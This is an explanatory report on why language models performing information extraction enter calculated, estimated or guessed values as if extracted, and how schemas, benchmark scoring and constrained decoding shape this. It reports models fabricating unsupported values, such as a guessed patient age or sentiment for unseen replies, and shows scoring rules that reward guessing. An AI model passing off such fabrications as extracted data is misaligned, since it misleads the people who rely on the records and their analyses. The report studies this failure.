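# Unsupported inference in information extraction: why language models report estimates and calculations as extracted values

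## What extraction asks of a model, and where a value can come from

Information extraction means reading a document and entering what it says into predefined fields, usually to store in a database. Insurers use it on claims, hospitals on discharge notes, and researchers on published trials whose results they want to pool. Until recently, people did most of this by hand. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) describes office staff who read filings, claims and purchase orders and typed the values into their company's systems.

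Large language models do a growing share of information extraction. These models learn from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and they write their answers one token at a time. Given a document and a list of fields, a model can return a filled record in seconds, but some of the values may appear nowhere in the document. The model may have calculated them, made a vague phrase precise, inferred them from indirect cues, or filled in something typical. These values may well be correct, but the record rarely shows which values came from the document and which did not.

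### Schemas, nulls and evidence

The list of fields is the schema. Each field has a name, a type such as text, number or date, and usually a description in plain words of what belongs in it. Zhang and colleagues write the whole task as a function:

$$f: (\text{document}, \text{schema}) \mapsto (\text{structured data}, \text{evidence})$$

A schema applies to every document of one kind, so an invoice schema has to cover invoices from all vendors, however different they look. Schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, a standard for describing data as pairs of names and values.

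Documents often lack a value for something the schema covers, and null exists to mark that absence. According to JSON Schema's *null* page, null is the only value of its type, separate from 0, false and an empty string. Returning null also differs from leaving the field out. A schema's author can mark a field as required, which means that it must appear in the output, but whether it can be null depends on its type. In the example on JSON Schema's *object* page, a required e-mail field of type "string" fails the check if it holds null, because null is not a string. So an author who writes "mean age: number, required" has ruled out the correct answer for every paper that does not report a mean age, perhaps without noticing.

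Closed lists of options raise the same problem. If a field accepts only "yes" or "no" and the document does not contain the answer, the model has no correct option to choose. Careful designers add an escape value, an allowed answer meaning that the source does not settle the matter. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), which works on hospital discharge summaries, offers "not_documented" in its lists and null for counts. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of the datasets that language researchers use, requires every field but accepts "Not stated", and its prompt forbids guessing. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extraction from images, instead tells the model to fill an unanswerable required field with the schema's default value, the first option on the list, or a row of hash signs, and to use null only where the schema allows it. Readers can easily recognize the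 hash signs as filler, but the first option on the list looks the same as an extracted answer.

Some schemas also have a place for an evidence quote, a passage copied from the source to support a value. *AtlasNLP* requires a page number and a quote of at most twenty words for each filled field. In *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026), a study of case reports on sarcoma (a cancer of bone and soft tissue), software rejects any non-empty answer whose quote does not occur in the abstract, and the model gets up to three attempts. This check confirms that the quote is real but not that it supports the value, which *SafePassage* (Barrow, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also requires. In an example from that paper, a model reading a Canadian refugee decision entered "Private" for the type of hearing and quoted the words "date(s) of hearing", which are in the document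 but have no bearing on whether the public could attend.

### Selecting text and writing it

Older extraction systems mostly selected words from the text they were given. An encoder model such as BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text but doesn't write it, labels each token of its input. In "Turing was born in London", it labels "Turing" as a person and "London" as a place. If a paper never gives the patients' mean age, such a model may label the wrong number, but it can't supply one that isn't in the text.

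*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out that these systems need a large labelled dataset for each task and cannot take on a new category without retraining. A generative model needs only a new schema and prompt. By 2023, there was enough work on generative extraction for Xu, Chen and colleagues to survey it as a separate paradigm in *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (2023).

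The change removed the direct link between a model's output and the source text. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, observe that generative models have no explicit mechanism for referring to parts of their input. They can only generate new text, with no guarantee that it matches the input. Even when the task is to copy, they tend to correct typos, change capitalization and fix factual errors. In the tests by Barrow and colleagues, 5 to 10% of the supposedly verbatim quotes from even the best models did not exactly match the document.

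Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema, can guarantee that a number field contains a number, but not that the number came from the input. Semin and colleagues built a stricter version that lets the model fill a chosen field only with a continuous stretch of the input. This works for names and phrases, but it would also block any answer that needs reformatting or arithmetic, and many useful fields need one or the other.

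Extraction was never purely a matter of copying, even in older systems. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the standard textbook in natural language processing, allows a field to hold either a segment of text or a time or amount "inferred through additional processing". Its example is a news story about a $6 United Airlines fare increase that "took effect Thursday", for which the filled record gives the effective date as 2006-10-26. In such a system, the conversion is a separate step that an engineer can inspect. A language model can read, convert, calculate and recall in a single run of tokens, and it reports every result in the same form.

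### One passage, eight fields

The example here is an invented passage from the report of a diabetes trial. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months.

> We enrolled 240 patients and assigned 118 to the drug and the rest to placebo. By week 12 about a third of the drug group had left. Mean HbA1c in the drug group fell from 8.4% to 7.6%.

A model fills eight fields from it:

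| Field | Value | Kind of value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients enrolled | 240 | stated | "enrolled 240 patients" |
| Drug group | 118 | stated | "assigned 118 to the drug" |
| Placebo group | 122 | calculated | 240 − 118 |
| HbA1c change, drug group | −0.8 points | calculated | 7.6 − 8.4 |
| Drug-group dropouts | 39 | estimated | 118 ÷ 3 = 39.3, rounded |
| Drug-group completers | 79 | calculated from an estimate | 118 − 39 |
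| Trial length | 12 weeks | inferred | "By week 12" |
| Mean age | 54 | guess | nothing in the passage |

The two calculated values follow necessarily from the text, provided that the HbA1c field means the difference between the two reported averages. The 39, however, is an estimate. If "about a third" covers anything from 30% to 36%, then between 36 and 42 patients left, and the model picked one number from that range. The subtraction that gives 79 is correct, but the result is as uncertain as the 39. It also depends on the trial having ended at week 12, since patients in a longer trial could have left later.

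The trial may not have ended at week 12. Reports often count dropouts at the final visit, so 12 weeks is a sensible reading, but a six-month trial with a check at week 12 would fit the passage just as well. The age of 54 may come from a pattern in other trials. Many diabetes trials enrol people in their fifties, and a model that has learned this can write a believable age for a trial it has no information about.

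The finished record contains only the first two columns, so it doesn't show that 240 and 54 were obtained in different ways. A researcher who pools dropout rates across trials would compute 39/118, or 33.1%, turning "about a third" into a figure with three significant digits.

A record can include where each value came from. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) describes a workflow for materials data that logs whether each value was taken directly from the text, calculated from other reported quantities, or read from a plot. When a paper omits the bulk modulus (a material's resistance to compression), the model computes it, and the workflow records the equation and inputs. Developers have to add this kind of logging. The general-purpose models and coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested return no source evidence by default.

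How many of the eight values count as extracted depends on the definition of extraction. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction* (Schneider, Maitra and colleagues, 2026) limits the task to facts "explicitly stated in a publication" and classes logical conclusions as reasoning. Under this rule, which is strict grounding, two of the eight count. The textbook definition allows several more. Google's *Introducing LangExtract*, the announcement of an extraction library, is the most permissive because it allows "inferred" information, meaning information from the model's own knowledge of the world, which is much closer to the 54 than to the 12 weeks. Any of these rules could suit some users, but a field called "dropouts", with no further description, doesn't specify which one applies.

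### True, supported, stated

Much of the confusion about such values comes from failing to distinguish whether a value is true, whether the source supports it, and whether the source states it.

In a well-known test of support, from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement *s* as attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary hearer would, at a chosen level of confidence, agree to "According to *P*, *s*". In their main example, a passage gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 at the time passes, although the number 25 is nowhere in the passage. A harder example gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes, the sum of three films' running times (178, 179 and 201 minutes). The hearer must also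 know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. A supported statement can therefore depend on arithmetic and some background knowledge, and people can disagree about how much is acceptable.

In the trial passage, 122 and −0.8 pass this test. "According to the passage, 39 patients left" should fail, while "about 39" would probably pass. Whether 12 weeks passes depends on the level of confidence required, and 54 fails at any level. Only 240 and 118 meet the narrower condition of being stated in the passage.

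A value's truth doesn't depend on whether the passage supports it. If the full report puts the mean age at 54, the guess is true, but the passage still doesn't support it. If 41 patients left, then 39 is false, though it was a fair reading of the sentence. And if the source misprints 420 as 240, the record contains a false value that the source supports. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factual accuracy out of their test and treat source quality separately.

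Writers define "hallucination", the usual name for a model's unsupported or false output, in different ways, so the word does not correspond to any one of these questions. In research on summaries it first meant unfaithfulness to a source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) already discusses "factual hallucinations", additions that are true but absent from the document, and reports no consensus on whether a summary may contain them. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, define the term as content that a reader cannot infer directly from the source, and find that much of this content agrees with world knowledge. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the term for confident incorrectness, a definition they found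 in only 35% of the recent papers they audited. A second, unrelated benchmark named *ExtractBench* (2026), from the company Contextual AI, applies the term to any value entered where the reference answer is null, and calls such a value fabricated.

So a mean age of 54 that happens to be true is a hallucination under Cao and colleagues' definition but not under Kim and colleagues'. The placebo count of 122 is not a hallucination under either definition, but it is one under Contextual AI's rule if the reference answer for that field is null.

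Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put part of the ambiguity into symbols. For an answer *a* and a reference *R*, they define two labels, each equal to 1 when the answer counts as a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

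Here $R \models c$ means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for *c*, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts *c*. The labels differ when a correct answer adds something true that the reference lacks. The researchers had people label answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then had the OpenAI model GPT-5.4 label the same answers. With a prompt in the style of the first definition, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of one model's 300 answers and missed one real error. With a prompt based on the second, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13.

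Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness to the source can be the right target when a task rests on given evidence, as extraction does. That target rules out the 54, which is true but unsupported, but leaves open whether a model should extract the 122, which the passage supports but does not state.

Converting dates and units can make it unclear whether a value still counts as stated in the document. Writing "26 October 2006" as 2006-10-26 changes only the format, and Zhang and colleagues convert all dates to one form before comparing them. Fixed unit conversions can be treated the same way, such as 12 weeks to 84 days, or an HbA1c of 8.4% to about 68 mmol/mol, the unit used in many countries. Rounding 12 weeks to "3 months" loses precision. Turning "Thursday" into a calendar date requires a second fact, the article's publication date. The result is a short calculation if the document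 gives that date, but a guess if the model fills in the year from memory.

The schema can lead a model to infer a value instead of extracting it. If the source gives only "October 2007" and the field accepts only complete dates, the model has to make up a day, most likely the first of the month. The sample schema in *SafePassage* splits a date into year, month and day and lets the last two be null, so the record can hold 2007 and 10 without a day.

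## Benchmark scoring: how an inferred value becomes a false positive

An extraction benchmark pairs each document with a schema and a set of reference answers. The scorer compares the model's record with the reference field by field, without any information about how the model arrived at each value. Before the model runs, people choose what to put in the reference for each field and how to score a field whose reference is null. Those choices therefore determine whether a placebo group size of 122 counts as a correct answer or an invention.

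### Scoring the trial passage

Most benchmarks report precision, recall and F1, which are computed from three counts. A true positive (TP) is a value that matches the reference. A false positive (FP) is a value the model enters where the reference is null, and a false negative (FN) is a reference value the model leaves out. If the model enters a value that differs from the reference value, some scorers count a false positive, some a false negative, and some both.

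$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision (*P*) is the share of entered values that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of reference values that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low.

The model that read the diabetes trial passage filled all eight fields. Suppose the reference follows strict grounding and lists 240 patients enrolled, 118 in the drug group, and null for everything else. The model then has two true positives, six false positives and no false negatives, so precision is 2/8, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.40. The placebo count of 122, which follows from the text, and the mean age of 54, which nothing in the text supports, each count as one false positive.

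Some scorers also give credit for a correct null. Every field then counts once in both denominators, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of fields that match. This model matched two of eight, so its F1 drops to 0.25. A more lenient benchmark might count sound calculations as correct and include 122 and −0.8 in the reference. The figure of 79 completers would still be wrong, because that subtraction starts from an estimate. With four true positives and four false positives, F1 rises to 0.67.

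The table compares this model with a second one that fills only the two stated fields, and with a record that has null in every field.

| Scoring rule | F1, fills all eight | F1, fills the two stated fields | F1, empty record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only stated values count | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The same, with credit for correct nulls | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Sound calculations also count | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
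| The same, with credit for correct nulls | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the third row the two models tie on F1, although one made four unsupported entries and the other made none. The first has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, while the second has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and F1 weights precision and recall equally. A user pooling the results of many trials might weight them very differently. The empty record illustrates a risk with sparse schemas. If most fields have no answer, a scorer that credits nulls gives a high score to a system that extracts nothing.

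### Two benchmarks named ExtractBench

Two unrelated benchmarks, both called ExtractBench, penalize a value in a blank field in different ways. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* (February 2026) distinguishes fields that hold a value, fields that hold an explicit null, and fields missing from the output. It separates omissions (missing fields where the reference has a value) from hallucinations (values where the reference is null) because a hallucination may put false information into a database, while an omission loses true information.

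The reported results don't make this distinction. Six models were tested on the benchmark's 35 documents and 12,867 reference values, but the results include only how often the output was valid JSON and what share of the fields passed. Among valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed. The other 27.1% mix wrong values, omissions and hallucinations in unknown proportions. A count of over-filled fields would also have been hard to interpret, because the prompt's instruction was to extract "all the required information", with no mention of null.

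LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction service called LlamaExtract, published its own *ExtractBench* in July 2026. The benchmark's prompts for general-purpose models and coding agents do tell them to use null for anything the document lacks. The scorer treats an omitted field as null and counts every single-value field in the denominators of both precision and recall. Returning a value for a field the document leaves blank therefore lowers both measures, while a correct null earns credit. This rule produced the first model's score of 0.25.

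But for repeated records, such as the rows of a long table, an extra row lowers only precision and a missing row lowers only recall. A gap between precision and recall therefore indicates missing or extra rows. It can't show blanks that the model filled in, because those change both scores by the same amount.

The rule also makes some guesses worthwhile. When the document does contain the answer, a wrong value and a null cost the same. Let *q* be the probability that the reference is null, and *p* the probability that the model's best guess is right when it isn't. Filling the field earns the point with probability $(1-q)p$, and leaving it null earns the point with probability $q$, so guessing pays whenever

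$$(1-q)\,p > q$$

To maximize its score, a model whose guesses are right half the time should fill in any field that is blank in fewer than a third of documents. The scoring rule therefore discourages guessing only for fields that are often blank, even though it looks strict.

LlamaIndex calls over-extraction the characteristic failure on dense forms, which are pages packed with labels, checkboxes and blanks, but gives no rate for it. Scores on those documents range from 54.4% to 95.5%, and over-extraction is only one cause of the lost points. The lowest-scoring system, from Datalab, timed out on 23 of the benchmark's 370 documents, and each missing output counts as zero.

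The clearest evidence is one worked example, a payment notice from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme. Each claim on the notice has a status, but the status fields for the service lines under it are blank. Datalab's system copied "APPROVES" and "DENIES" from the claims into these fields. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, filled them with part of a section heading. Datalab's entries are a reasonable inference, since a service line under a denied claim was presumably denied, and the heading text is nonsense. Each entry still counts as one wrong field.

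LlamaIndex's own product ranks first on the benchmark, with an F1 of 95.6%, compared with 93.6% for OpenAI's Codex, the highest-scoring coding agent. LlamaIndex wrote the schemas and the rules, but it has published the data and the scoring code so others can check the result.

### A formal grounding constraint

The most explicit statement of the strict position comes from battery research. Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026), in *BatteryLake*, describe a system that collects facts about public battery-ageing datasets, such as the cells' chemistry and the test temperature, from the datasets' web pages and the accompanying papers. For each field *f*, the system returns a value $v_f$, a verbatim quote $e_f$, the number $s_f$ of the source document that the quote came from, and a confidence score. The symbol $\bot$ stands for abstention. The output must satisfy a grounding constraint:

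$$v_f \neq \bot \;\Rightarrow\; e_f \text{ occurs in source } E_{s_f} \text{ and } e_f \text{ entails } v_f$$

With $v_f^*$ as the reference answer, the paper distinguishes four outcomes:

| Outcome | Model's answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct extraction | a value | the same value |
| Incorrect extraction | a value | a different value |
| Correct abstention | $\bot$ | $\bot$ |
| Hallucination | a value | $\bot$ |

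None of the four names covers a model that abstains when the source gives the answer. The system's objective accounts for that failure, since the goal is to fill as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among filled fields, $\mathbb{P}[v_f \neq v_f^* \mid v_f \neq \bot]$, under a set limit. On the trial passage, the first model fills 8/8 fields with an error rate of 6/8, and the second fills 2/8 with no errors.

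A value can satisfy the constraint, which relates it to the source, and still be scored as a hallucination, because the outcomes depend on the reference. The value 122 satisfies the constraint because the passage entails it. But if the annotator decided that the paper doesn't state a placebo count and entered $\bot$, 122 is scored as a hallucination. Annotators could prevent this by applying the entailment test when they write the reference, but then they have to work out every value that the text entails.

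Inferences from outside knowledge fail both tests. The system's instructions forbid the model to infer a battery's chemistry from the name of a dataset, or test settings from what laboratories usually do. Zhu and colleagues argue that such plausible fabrications are worse than missing data because they corrupt later analyses unnoticed. Their software rejects a value if its quote doesn't occur in the source, but the model and human reviewers must judge whether the quote entails the value. They publish no error rates for the extraction step, so it isn't known how many unsupported values get through.

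### How people make reference answers, and change them

For ordinary business documents, LlamaIndex has several extraction systems fill in the same schema, and any answer they all give, including null, becomes the candidate reference. Where they disagree, two coding agents inspect the page, and a person settles whatever the agents can't. If more than one reading is defensible, LlamaIndex treats the schema as the problem and rewrites the field's description. This is a sensible way to handle ambiguity, and a description such as "planned length of the trial, null if not stated" would settle the dispute over the 12 weeks.

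Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence when the systems tend to make the same inferences. If every system interpreted "By week 12" as a 12-week trial, that inference could enter the reference without human review, and a later system that returned null would be marked wrong. LlamaIndex tries to limit this by choosing systems from different model families.

People check every field on the benchmark's scanned forms, and they need conventions for what a blank means. An unmarked checkbox counts as false, even if that copy of the form lacks the box, but a checkbox on a page missing from the filing counts as null. For some checkboxes, the scorer accepts either answer.

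Sibue, Muñoz Garza and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of missing value in *EXSTRUCTINY*, a benchmark from the bank J.P. Morgan. Null means that the document doesn't contain the item at all, and an empty string means that the form has a place for it that nobody filled in. In 41% of their queries, at least one requested item is missing from the document. By their count, four earlier datasets of questions about documents contain no such queries, so those datasets can't measure over-filling.

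Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted about two thirds of the question-and-answer pairs in *EXSTRUCTINY*, and human validators then made an average of 25.5 edits to each drafted pair. Many of these edits corrected page numbers or the position of a value, but 12% deleted something the model had put in. After the corrections, validators who checked each other's edits agreed on 96.2% of the individual answers.

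Benchmark builders can avoid having to read the answers off each document by choosing the answers first and generating the document from them. For *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026), IBM researchers filled blank government forms with made-up values. Some of the answers were still wrong, because a language model had matched the slots on each form to the fields of the schema and sometimes mixed up neighbours such as city and state. After automated checks, an audit by another model and a manual review, the researchers excluded 610 fields and estimated that the rest were about 98.5% accurate.

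The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 98.0%. On 91 of the 1,777 documents, no model got every field right. The researchers examined a sample of these and traced most of the top models' errors to mistakes in the reference. Scores this high no longer distinguish model errors from benchmark errors.

### One count, three hallucination rates

In one study, experts changed the reference answers after they had seen the model's output. Shah-Mohammadi, Im and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twenty papers on people's exposure to pollution and other hazards. For every sensor in a paper, the model had to fill 38 fields, from manufacturer to warranty period, and enter "N/A" where the paper didn't give the information. Two experts extracted the same fields by hand, compared the model's output with their own answers, and settled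 disagreements by going back to the text.

In a few cases, the model inferred a value and the experts disagreed about whether the paper really reported it. They eventually accepted the inference and changed the reference, so these values don't count as hallucinations. In another case, the reference listed monitoring stations in Shanghai as a sensor because the paper used data from the city's monitoring network. GPT-4o had answered "N/A". The experts decided that a database is not a device and changed the reference to "N/A" too.

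Both decisions are defensible, but the first rewards an inference while the second rewards a refusal to infer, and both brought the reference closer to the model's answer. Experts may find a model's output more persuasive if they see it while settling the reference. The study doesn't report how many answers changed, so readers can't calculate the hallucination rate under the original reference.

The published rate has a median of 2.63% per sensor, which is one field in 38, and a mean of 3.54%. It covers the 29 sensors that GPT-4o found, out of 36. The figures for individual sensors add up to 39 unsupported values, and the rate depends heavily on what one divides 39 by:

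| Denominator | Size | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All fields (29 sensors × 38) | 1,102 | 3.5% |
| Fields that the paper doesn't answer | about 870 | about 4.5% |
| Values that the model entered | about 270 | about 14% |

The last two rows are estimates. On average, the papers contained answers for about 8 of the 38 fields per sensor. The estimates assume that the 29 sensors were typical and that GPT-4o filled every field that had an answer, which is consistent with the reported recall of 1.00 for these sensors. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues mention the second denominator but prefer the first, because the number of unanswered fields varies between sensors.

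A fixed denominator makes sensors comparable, but it also makes the rate depend on the number of fields in the schema. Thirteen of the 38 fields, including patent number and battery capacity, had no answer in any of the papers. Adding more such fields would lower the rate further if the model left them blank. Someone wondering whether the paper supports a filled value needs the third rate, which is about one in seven.

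The study's other scores also need careful reading. Precision equals accuracy for every sensor, which suggests that the calculation counted correct "N/A" answers as true positives, contrary to the study's own definition. An output with "N/A" in every field would match the reference on 79% of them. For one paper, the four sensors have a hallucination rate of 10.53% and an accuracy of 0.97, but four wrong fields out of 38 would limit accuracy to 0.89.

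### Values without a curated counterpart

The drug companies Bayer and Roche applied a stricter rule to old reports of animal toxicology studies. They wanted to reuse the untreated animals in those reports as comparison groups for new studies, which requires details such as whether the animals had fasted before a blood test. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) compared the extracted details with values that experts had curated for 244 Bayer and 202 Roche reports.

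Any value without a curated counterpart counted as a false positive. In the paper's example, the model entered "fasted" where the curator had written "Not Available". Answers that were right but vague counted as true positives, such as "oral" when the curated value was "oral gavage" (through a tube into the stomach).

The false positives were concentrated where reports were incomplete. For the anaesthetic given before blood collection, Roche's pipeline had a recall of 100% and a precision of 73%. One recurring cause was that the model failed to separate anaesthetics from the drugs used to kill the animals when reports listed them together without labels. Bayer's pipeline had a precision of only 32.5% on its anaesthesia field. In another Roche error, the model entered Mauritius as the supplier of the animals from the phrase "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys".

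Bayer's average precision across 28 fields also fell, from 97.9% on the reports that the team had used to refine its prompts to 95.1% on new ones. Almost half of the new studies had not followed good laboratory practice, the regulatory standard for such work, compared with a fifth of the earlier ones. Studies that don't follow it often leave out details, which Vieira-Vieira and colleagues think probably explains the drop. If they are right, the pipeline's precision will vary between archives, depending on how much the reports omit.

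When a Bayer report lacked a detail, the curators looked for it in other company records if they could, so some curated values came from outside the reports. The model had only the report, so if it correctly returned null for a missing detail, that could count as a false negative.

In its general instructions, Bayer told the model to extract only what the text explicitly supported. For the animals' strain, however, it told the model to assume one if the report gave none: beagle for a dog, cynomolgus for a monkey, Wistar for a rat. An assumed "beagle" is a guess, but it counted as a true positive if the curator also wrote "beagle". A guess that the designers had asked for could therefore raise the score, even though inferences they hadn't asked for lowered it.

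### What strict scoring protects, and what it costs

Strict scoring is easier for other people to check. A reviewer can confirm a stated value by finding it on the page, but to check a derived value, they have to redo the reasoning and decide whether it was good enough. Annotators face the same difficulty when they write the reference. The sensor experts disagreed about whether a paper had reported something at all, and accepting inferred values creates more of these disagreements.

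It also keeps assumptions out of the data, such as a guess about whether animals had fasted. In the Bayer and Roche study's analysis of control animals, fasted cynomolgus monkeys had about 13% lower blood glucose, and fasted Wistar Han rats had about 41% lower triglycerides (a blood fat). A guess of "fasted" would often be right, since most studies with a known status used fasted animals, but a wrong guess would put animals in the wrong comparison group, and nothing in the record would show the error. The pipeline could report the status as unknown, so the researchers were able to leave those studies out.

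One objection to strict scoring is that it discards true and useful values. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues regard GPT-4o's correct inferences as a strength, because experts had confirmed them and they made the records more complete. Strict F1 also penalizes 122 and 54 equally, so removing sound calculations from a model's output raises the score as much as removing the same number of guesses. Counting calculations and guesses separately would fix this.

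How much information a user loses when a field is null depends largely on the schema. If the placebo count is null, anyone can recover it by subtracting 118 from 240, because both numbers are in the record. The fall in HbA1c can't be recovered this way, because the eight fields have no place for the averages of 8.4% and 7.6%. A null there loses information that the paper reported, and the user has to go back to the document. Schema designers can avoid much of the loss by asking for the inputs as well as the result, or by accepting a calculation that the model labels as one. For the dropouts, they need a text field that can hold "about a third". Changing the schema wouldn't help with the 12 weeks or the mean age, because the passage doesn't settle either value and null is accurate.

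## Controlled experiments on the answer format

Benchmarks measure how often models fill fields that should stay blank, but not whether the answer format causes this. Testing that requires an experiment that changes only the form of the answer and keeps the document and question fixed. The format could matter in two ways. The software that generates the output can make it impossible for a model to decline, and a request for a completed form can lead a model to complete it even when it could have declined.

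### How constrained decoding blocks an answer

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary software picks the next token from that distribution. Constrained decoding adds a check before the pick. In the general procedure that *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes, the software tests each token in the vocabulary as a continuation of the output so far. It gives the token *t* a mask value $m(t)$ of 1 if the output would still fit the schema and 0 if it would not. It then sets the probability of every failing token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

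$$p'(t)=\frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p(u)}$$

The set of valid tokens changes as the output grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a schema with a single number field called "value". An opening brace is valid at the start, but not once the model has written the first letters of the field name. OpenAI's software converts the schema into a grammar in advance, so it can quickly look up the valid tokens after each step.

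Suppose a model has to report the sentiment of the replies to a post, but the replies are missing and the schema accepts only "mixed", "positive" and "negative". For simplicity, treat each possible answer as one token.

| Answer | Model's probability | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | 0.90 | 0 |
| "mixed" | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| "positive" | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "negative" | 0.01 | 0.10 |

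The three allowed answers had a combined probability of 0.10, so the software divides each by 0.10. If it always picks the most probable token, it will return "mixed" every time, and the record will not show that the model gave this answer a probability of only 0.06. Similarly, when a schema requires a number and rules out null, the model can only write digits.

The feasible mass, *F*, is the combined probability of the allowed answers. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that it determines how far the constraint distorts the model's distribution. For a single step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is $-\ln F$. This is about 2.3 in the example, but would be only 0.1 if the allowed answers started with 90% of the probability.

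An escape value helps only if the model gives it enough probability. Suppose that, of the 0.90 probability of declining to answer, 0.88 belonged to sentences such as "No replies are visible" and only 0.02 to the token "insufficient_evidence". If the schema allows that token but not the sentences, the allowed outputs have a total probability of 0.12. The escape value then gets 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17, while "mixed" gets 0.50, so the model can still decline but usually won't.

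These probabilities are invented. A real model may be much less likely to abstain by the time it reaches the field, because its prompt usually includes the schema and it has already written an opening brace and the field's name. Experiments are needed to measure how often masking replaces an abstention with a value.

### What vendors tell developers

According to OpenAI's current guide to structured outputs, a schema must list every field as required. Developers can make a field optional in practice by giving it a type that accepts either a value or null. OpenAI also warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can produce hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. It advises developers to tell the model in the prompt to return empty parameters or a set sentence in such cases.

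That advice works better for text and lists than for numbers. In the guide's example for research papers, the title, authors, abstract and keywords are required and cannot be null. The model can return an empty string for a missing abstract and an empty list if a paper has no keywords. A number has no empty form, so a required field for mean age must allow null.

The guide's example of a nullable field is a temperature unit with the type "string or null" and the permitted values F and C. The JSON Schema standard requires a value to satisfy both rules, so null is valid only if it is also one of the permitted values. A developer who copies the example should check that the model can return null.

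Other vendors say more bluntly that required fields can lead a model to make up values. Google Cloud's *Structured output* explains that fields are optional by default and that marking one as required forces the model to provide a value. If the prompt lacks the necessary context, the model guesses, mainly from its training data. *Optional fields*, by dottxt, a company that sells constrained-generation software, warns that requiring every field forces the model to hallucinate missing values, and recommends requiring only the fields that an application can't work without.

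Anthropic's *Strict tool use* presents guaranteed schema conformance as a benefit because Claude might otherwise omit required fields and break the program that receives the output. That benefit is real, but a missing field can also be the only sign that the source lacked a value. None of these pages reports how often required fields lead to made-up values.

### PhantomFill: the same question in three formats

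The most direct measurement appeared in July 2026. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models questions that their inputs could not answer. The main set has forty social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people reacted, in one of three formats:

- **Prose:** two to four sentences, in which the model is free to say that it can't tell.
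- **JSON with an escape value:** every field accepts either "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- **JSON with required fields:** the model must choose a sentiment from a closed list, give a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote, with no way to decline.

In the JSON formats, a program counts an output as fabricated if it gives a concrete value that the input can't support. For prose, another language model judges whether the output is fabricated. Usman also ran a control in which three real replies agreed, to detect any model that always declined.

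Nine of the thirteen models, with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters, have weights that anyone can download and run. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model fabricated an answer.

| Model | Prose | Escape value | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
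| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 3B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |

The effect was clearest in GPT-5.5, which fabricated an answer in one of forty prose trials, in none of the trials with an escape value, and in all forty trials with required fields. It could evidently detect that the replies were missing, since it almost always declined to answer when the format allowed it.

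When the fields are required, however, every valid output contains a fabrication, because each sentiment option is a claim about replies that the model hasn't seen. A model that always follows the schema must therefore score 100%. The result measures whether GPT-5.5 breaks the requested format, which it never did.

The Claude models often wrote a prose explanation instead of JSON. Haiku did so in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. Usman calls this a "refusal tax", because a program that expects JSON will treat these responses as a crash. Only GPT-5.5 with an escape value avoided both fabrication and broken output throughout.

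### Enforced schemas and explicit instructions

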